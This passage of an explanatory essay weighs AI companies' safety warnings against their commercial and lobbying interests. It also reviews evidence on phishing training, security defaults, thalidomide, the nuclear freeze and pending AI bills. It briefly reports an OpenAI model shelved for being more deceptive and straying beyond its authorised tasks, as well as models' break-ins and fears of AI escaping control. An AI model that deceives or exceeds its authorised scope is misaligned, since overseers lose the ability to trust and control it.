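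The companies' record supports the experts' fear. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international summits, and found 249 cases that matched their patterns of corporate influence. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and is red tape. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety documents and reviews only from developers of the most advanced models. Companies that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors should have welcomed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades, but warns that AI companies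 could still gain power over a central regulator.

A company can also accept that a danger is serious and use the uncertainty around it to delay a law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2024 both called the science of testing AI models "nascent". Amodei gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that, as a result, companies run the tests, set the thresholds and promise to act if a model crosses them, while governments wait. They don't say that the tests are useless. Amodei was right that the science was young, so a regulator would have to decide whether that justified waiting or paying for better tests.

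Companies don't appear to be overwhelming American regulators with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Relative to the length of their comments, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is good evidence about written comments, but companies can also influence laws by talking to officials in private or drafting bills themselves.

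#### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

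Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Banning fees that depend on an audit's outcome wouldn't prevent this, because a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

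Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the draft's instructions for the court. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override several state laws on advanced AI, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later. Hashim did say that the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

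Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put months-old proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas, such as slowing AI development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that a company that offers a bill as a starting point must be willing to accept something like it.

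The draft is evidence of a company seeking rules it would find comfortable, but it doesn't fit the classic story of shutting out competitors, because lax audits would be cheap for newcomers too. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wanted protection from arbitrary orders because the Trump administration had singled it out. The background supports this. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A company that has just fought off one official order understandably wants the next one to go through a court, though the same requirement would protect a company with a dangerous model.

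Warnings probably helped Anthropic indirectly. Its reputation for taking the danger seriously is one reason legislators would read a bill it had written. But the draft would have made it harder for the government to act on those warnings. Congress had passed neither bill by early December, so by Wei and colleagues' definition no regulatory capture had occurred.

### Who pays for the safety groups?

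Some of the people who fund warnings about AI have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports groups that work on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research and has supported the Center for AI Safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs that centre, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

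Companies and their executives now directly fund political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a rival group that campaigns against strict state laws, has raised more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies have also accused critics of serving a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for documents in its court fight with Musk. Encode said that Musk hadn't funded it.

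These ties give people a reason to look for bias, and the reaction to the leaked bill is one way to check for it. If Anthropic's allies controlled the safety groups, we would expect the groups to praise the draft or keep quiet. Instead, Calvin said it had made him "viscerally angry", and LawAI's Bullock criticised it in public. So did Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits and was founded by a former OpenAI employee. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company on the defensive. The Center for AI Safety also published the research on safetywashing, which gives customers a reason to distrust the companies' claims.

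Tallinn has funded groups that want to stop the business he invested in, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The worldwide halt the institute wants would presumably destroy much of the value of his shares. He also signed the 2023 letter in favor of a pause.

Money can still affect what people leave out, as it did when security companies rarely reported attacks on dissidents. Safety groups funded by a company's investors might criticise that company slightly less often than its competitors, or prefer rules that companies can accept. Researchers who hope to work at Anthropic might soften what they write without being asked. Testing this would require comparing several years of public statements from groups that had received such money with statements from groups that hadn't, much as Maschmeyer and colleagues did with 700 security reports.

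### Warnings that cost something

Some people who warn about AI have little to gain from its sales. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning the public. Yoshua Bengio, a fellow AI pioneer, has said that people who prioritise safety should leave the leading AI companies, which seems unlikely to be meant as promotion for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that former staff could keep their shares, but his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere because he expected to lose them when he refused.

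People who are independent of the AI companies can still benefit from warning about AI. An author wants to sell books, and a charity that warns of extinction needs donors who fear it. A person can also give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, so such a sacrifice is evidence that a warning isn't a trick, but not that a catastrophe is likely.

Safety concerns sometimes hurt AI companies as well. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Unlike a frightening speech by an executive, a missed release loses sales. The loss may have been small, though, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

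Opponents can also use a company's warnings against it. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited the company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may fail, but companies concerned only with sales would have had reason to avoid such statements.

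Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Americans who hear that future AI could be vastly more powerful naturally ask why the companies are racing to build it. To critics, executives who warn about catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development sound like hypocrites or salesmen. If the warnings are marketing, they have left the public with a low opinion of the companies.

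### Selling the hazard and the remedy

Like security companies, AI companies control much of the evidence for their warnings. Before April 2026, almost nobody outside Anthropic could have known what Mythos could do, just as few people outside McAfee could have checked its server logs in 2011. Reporters had to repeat Anthropic's account until AISI tested the model. Anthropic then offered its own product as the remedy, giving selected defenders access to the model that had caused the alarm.

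The two industries have different reasons to exaggerate, however. McAfee couldn't stop strangers from writing viruses, so a customer who believed its warnings had good reason to buy antivirus software. OpenAI and Anthropic can each stop building more powerful models, so a customer who believes their most serious warnings has a reason to ask her legislator for a law that makes them stop.

AI companies that warn about the technology they are building usually justify continuing by saying that others would carry on without them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls this approach "doom trolling" in an essay quoted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*. He cites an Anthropic report warning that AI might soon design its own successors and that humans might lose control of them. Many readers thought the report called for a pause. Newport points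 out that Anthropic wrote that slowing down would be right "if it were possible", but that it would have to keep going while less cautious developers did.

An AI company can argue that if someone is certain to build a dangerous system, the public is better off when a careful company builds it first. This argument helps the company sell its products, as "not if but when" did for security companies. It may be correct, since a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others. But because it also lets the company keep selling, outsiders should ask for evidence that the company would stop if its competitors did. One test is whether it supports a law that would bind all of them, which Anthropic's leaked draft would have done only weakly.

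AI companies also have a reason to understate some dangers, which security companies seldom had. McAfee wasn't to blame when a virus destroyed a customer's files, but an AI company may have to pay when its chatbot harms a child. A company thinking only of money would therefore talk more about a catastrophe in ten years than about injuries its current products cause. This fits the suspicion that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the companies have also publicized nearer dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their own models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, and Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could soon eliminate many entry-level office jobs.

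## What makes protective behaviour last

Even an honest warning from someone with nothing to sell does little good if its readers return to their old habits within a few months. Researchers have seldom checked whether readers do. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies*, examined 97 papers on explaining security to the public and concluded that the field had done too little long-term research.

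Much of the best long-term evidence comes from employers, who can send the same staff fake phishing emails for months and record who clicks. Most of the rest comes from companies that stopped asking people to protect themselves and changed their settings for them.

### Training people to spot fake emails

Many employers make staff take a yearly online security course. Many also use embedded training, in which the employer sends a simulated phishing email and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

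*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both kinds of training among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. Staff had taken the yearly course on different dates, so the researchers could check whether its effect wore off. They found no effect even soon after the course. People who had finished it within the past month clicked on the fake emails about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

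To test embedded training, the organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw a lesson after clicking, either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and the fifth saw only an error message. The trained groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. About 10 percent of staff clicked in a typical simulation, so training would cut the number of clicks per 1,000 recipients from about 100 to 83, though a single click may be enough for an intruder.

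The topic of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2 percent of staff clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

Staff completed only 24 percent of their lesson sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. They completed repeat lessons as often as first ones, so fatigue probably wasn't the reason. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left one unfinished. That could mean the lesson worked or that careful people are more likely to finish lessons. But people who finished a page of tips did no better than those who didn't, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson worked.

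An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had a worse result. A large company sent eight fake emails to each of more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. The company also divided the same employees into three groups, two of which saw a warning at the top of each fake email. The researchers counted clicks and dangerous actions, such as typing in a password.

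| Group | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Training page | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| No warning on the email | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 |

The half of the employees with the training page performed dangerous actions 27 percent more often than the other half. Of those who remembered seeing the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, so it may have given them false confidence.

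The warnings on the emails cut clicks by about two-thirds. They appeared when staff were deciding whether to click, so nobody had to remember a lesson from the spring. However, the company put them only on its own fake emails, and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on harmless emails and so might become less effective.

One habit that did last was reporting suspicious emails. The company had added a button for this, and staff used it at a steady rate for the whole 15 months. About a tenth of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes. Employees who got a message confirming they had caught a malicious email went on to report more.

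#### Does a failed test make the next one worse?

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Much of that gap is because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that failing a test without consequences may embolden people.

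Lesson pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. The pages were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker than a trial. But the result fits the experience with the reporting button, since both gave staff something simple to do.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Twenty companies in one European group sent more than 13,000 fake emails to about 1,300 employees during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action dropped from 8.5 to 4.2 percent, with most of the improvement in the first six months.

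Every employee was in the programme, though, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. The most successful email fooled 36 percent of recipients and two fooled nobody, so a run of weaker emails could look like learning. Results also fluctuated as new staff arrived, which means an employer would have to keep paying for the training even if it works.

Other trials suggest that better lessons are unlikely to solve the problem. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested lectures and interactive exercises at an American financial technology company with 12,511 employees, and neither clearly changed how often staff clicked on phishing emails or reported them. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and others found small improvements from embedded training. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who received only an email warning of consequences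 for failing again did just as well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, and reminders have to be repeated.

### Removing the decision

In the invented example of the IT department, 150 of 200 staff said they would switch on two-step login, but only 60 did. The department could instead have switched it on for everybody.

Google offered two-step login to its users in 2011. Seven years later Grzegorz Milka, a Google engineer, said that fewer than one in ten active accounts used it. In 2021 the company started enrolling people automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people this way, and that hijackings of their accounts had halved as a result. Kim, who was responsible for account security at Google, did not explain how the company measured the fall.

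The protection itself can be stronger than that figure suggests. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), researchers at Microsoft estimated that intruders had compromised 0.0079 percent of business accounts that required a second proof of identity and 1.0071 percent of those that did not:

- Reduction in risk = 1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.2 percent

But people and companies that choose this protection may be more careful in other ways too. Google's figure is probably a better guide to what a default can achieve, because Google enrolled people who had never chosen it.

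GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, made two-step login compulsory for selected contributors from March 2023. According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95 percent of those it asked complied. The company had feared a surge in requests for help, but requests about two-step login fell by a third after it redesigned the setup process. It also asked people to check their settings 28 days after they enrolled. A quarter of users then fixed a mistake or replaced a lost device, and some of them would otherwise have locked themselves out.

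A default or requirement lasts because doing nothing leaves people protected. An employee can forget why the company turned on two-step login and still be safe. She can also resent it, which is one reason the employer loses some goodwill. Some people have no phone or cannot install software on the computers they use, so a strict requirement may shut them out.

#### Forced password changes

Companies can also make password changes mandatory after a breach. *An Empirical Analysis of Enterprise-Wide Mandatory Password Updates* (Mirian, Ho and colleagues, 2023) covers a university that required 9,744 employees to choose new passwords in 2021. The university sent up to four weekly emails and then interrupted people when they logged in. Finally, it set random passwords for anyone who still hadn't chosen a new one.

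Among the employees who changed their password exactly once, 71 percent did so during the weeks of emails and another 5 percent in the quiet month that followed. The remaining 24 percent waited until the university began interrupting their logins or threatening to cut off their access. About 5 percent of all employees never changed their password, often because their jobs rarely involved a computer. In Zou and colleagues' trial, by comparison, about a quarter of the people who read advice to change a breached password said they had done so.

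Making people change a password doesn't guarantee that they will choose a better one. Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted regulators to make companies force a reset after a breach, even though they found that 12 of the 21 people who changed a breached password chose one that was no stronger. According to ITPro's *Struggling with mandatory password change policies?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that people who have to change a password will probably choose something similar to the old one. This warning applies most to routine changes every few months. After a breach, even a similar password is usually better than the one criminals already have.

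Some rules work for years without further messages. Nisenoff, Golla and Ur (2023), in *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University*, studied 20 years of passwords at the University of Chicago. The researchers generated guesses from data stolen from other websites, and the university's security team checked them against its scrambled records. The guesses matched 14,161 passwords, half of which had stayed valid for at least 6.2 years. The number of accounts vulnerable to these guesses rose every year until late 2014, then started to fall. The fall coincided with an increase in the minimum length of new passwords from eight characters to 12. The timing doesn't prove that the longer minimum caused the fall, but earlier rule changes had less effect. The university later required current staff and students to use two-step login, so a guessed password alone no longer opens their accounts.

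### Security built in by the maker

After thieves stole data from Capita, a contractor that held records for a British university pension scheme, the scheme told its members that their names, dates of birth and national insurance numbers had leaked. Members then had to open accounts with a credit agency and watch for fraud themselves. Das Chowdhury, Renaud and Rashid (2024), in *When Data Breaches Happen, Where Does the Buck Stop?*, use the case to argue that companies leave victims to manage a risk they did not create. They surveyed 175 people, 131 of whom said they had been victims, and found that victims generally had to recover with little help.

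The survey's sample was too small to show how common this is. The victim has to do some of the work herself, because only she knows which payments on her bank statement are hers. But a company can cancel stolen passwords and avoid collecting national insurance numbers it doesn't need.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a similar argument about software in April 2023, when it published guidance called Secure by Design with partner agencies in other countries. It asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, for example by including two-step login at no extra charge and no longer shipping devices with a shared factory password. Customers would then need fewer warnings.

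In May 2024, 68 companies signed a CISA pledge to make progress on seven such goals within a year. The pledge was voluntary, with no penalty for failure, and the two officials most associated with the programme left CISA in April 2025. Britain has instead banned the sale of consumer devices with a universal, easily guessed password since April 2024. In 2016 criminals had used a list of about 60 common factory logins to hijack hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices. A person who buys a camera in Britain benefits from the law without needing to know about it or the attack.

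### Making a plan

Some protective actions can't be made automatic. An employer can offer free flu vaccinations, but the employee still has to turn up. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to act if they decide in advance when and where, for example "if it is Tuesday lunchtime, then I will go to the clinic". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of these if-then plans in 2006 and found an effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals, about twice the average effect of frightening messages.

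Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on 3,272 employees of an American company, using clinic records to see who got a flu vaccination. Of those who received only a reminder listing the clinic's times, 33.1 percent were vaccinated. Asking employees to write down the date and time they planned to go raised this by 4.2 percentage points, while asking for the date alone made no clear difference. The effect is smaller than Gollwitzer and Sheeran's average, but adding a line to a printed form costs almost nothing.

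The method seems to work for computer security too. Zou and colleagues describe an experiment by Story and others in which if-then plans helped people who intended to use secure mobile payments start using them. The researchers checked after only one week, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had formed a habit.

Plans can also help with political action. Before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask some voters what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout rose by 4.1 percentage points among the people they reached, while an ordinary call encouraging people to vote had no clear effect. Later trials found smaller effects or none. A plan would do nothing for someone who doubts that voting or calling a legislator will help, and that doubt is the bigger obstacle to action on AI.

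### Repeated fear with help attached

One of the most famous advertisements in the US campaign "Tips From Former Smokers" showed Terrie Hall, who had throat cancer, getting ready for the day. She put in her false teeth, put on a wig and tied a scarf over the hole in her neck. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began the campaign in March 2012 and ran new versions for years. The advertisements gave a phone number for free help with quitting, or a website address.

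Tim McAfee and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 3,000 smokers before and after the campaign's first three months. The share who had tried to quit in the previous three months rose from 31.1 to 34.8 percent. They estimated that the campaign led 1.64 million more smokers to try to quit, and that 220,000 of them were not smoking when it ended. The study had no comparison group, so other causes may account for some of the rise. Other causes are a less likely explanation for the increase in helpline calls, which more than doubled from the same weeks of the previous year.

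In a longer study, Rebecca Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2020) compared smokers in places where the advertisements ran more often with smokers in places where they ran less often. They estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the campaign led to 16.4 million attempts to quit and got about a million people to stay off cigarettes for at least six months.

On these figures, about one attempt in 16 succeeded. The campaign produced lasting results partly because it kept reaching smokers who had failed before, with advertisements showing new people and new illnesses. Calls to the helpline dropped when the CDC took the advertisements off the air for a week in 2013 and rose again when they came back. The fear therefore faded fast, but smokers who quit while the advertisements were running no longer needed them.

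Smokers could start quitting the day they saw a warning, and they could phone a counsellor for help. Cigarette taxes and smoking bans also discouraged smoking for years. A warning about AI would lack several of these advantages.

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) draws together meta-analyses from several fields to compare many ways of changing behaviour. Among programmes aimed at individuals, those that taught people facts had the least effect, those that changed beliefs or emotions had only somewhat more, and those that built habits had the most. Among programmes that changed people's circumstances, the most effective made the behaviour easier to access, for example by bringing a vaccine to people's workplace.

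Legal and administrative sanctions came last in that second group. Whether this counts against using laws to protect people depends on whom the law binds. Fining an office worker for a weak password doesn't make a strong one easier to remember. A law that requires manufacturers to build in two-step login gives her access to protection, and providing access was the most effective approach in the review.

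### Defaults in politics

A default is what happens when people do nothing. If American voters and legislators do nothing about AI, companies can keep releasing more capable models. A frightened citizen can't change that default on her own, and a legislator's promise to her may lapse when the news turns to other topics.

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how the public suddenly becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would require and gradually loses interest. He also observed that institutions and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it. A rule or agency that keeps working after voters lose interest serves the same purpose as an automatic setting on a computer.

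#### Thalidomide

Until 1962, American law let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or malformed limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States.

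Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. In July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. By October Congress had passed a stronger law without a single vote against it. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it.

That rule still stands, though few voters now think about thalidomide. Critics say the rule has also done lasting harm. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that the delays harmed patients. A protective default can keep good products from people as well as bad ones, even after the alarm has passed.

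#### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze had far more public support than Kefauver's bill. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York. Voters backed the idea in almost every state that put it on the ballot that year, and about 70 percent of Americans supported it in polls.

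The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected a similar one on 31 October. Three weeks later *The Day After* showed a huge television audience what a nuclear war might look like. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. The movement shrank quickly after that and in 1987 merged with another peace group.

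The campaign left behind no law or agency of its own, but it may still have had an effect. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiating with the Soviet Union, and the two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev.

When the thalidomide news broke, Kefauver already had a drug bill, an existing agency could enforce it, and the remedy needed no other country's agreement. The nuclear freeze needed Soviet consent, and Reagan could answer it with his own proposals for arms talks and missile defence. Thalidomide had also injured children, while the war that people feared in 1982 had not happened. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. A worldwide halt to advanced AI resembles the freeze in most of these respects, while a rule that companies must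 test models before release is closer to the drug law.

#### Rules that need no new alarm

The first American rules to follow the AI warnings of 2023 did not last. In October of that year, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, which required only his signature. Institutions have fared better. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, was still operating in 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos.

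Compulsory incident reporting can supply evidence when the public isn't paying attention. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier but had no way to warn pilots elsewhere. Two years later the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and others to report near misses. It works without anyone having to be frightened and still receives reports, which now number about two million.

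Computer security got its own reporting law much later. Congress rejected the bill that Leon Panetta called for in 2012, but in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Companies don't have to comply until CISA finishes the rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. A law can outlast public attention and still do very little if nobody presses the agency responsible to put it into effect.

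In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, but a legal duty to report matters most for companies that would prefer not to.

#### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

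An approval requirement and a power to block differ in what would happen if the regulator did nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, as the 1962 law did for drugs. Under a power to block, a company could release a model unless officials stepped in, so the public would depend on officials noticing the danger in time. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

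The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and models could be far more capable by then.

The ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September has not passed either. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
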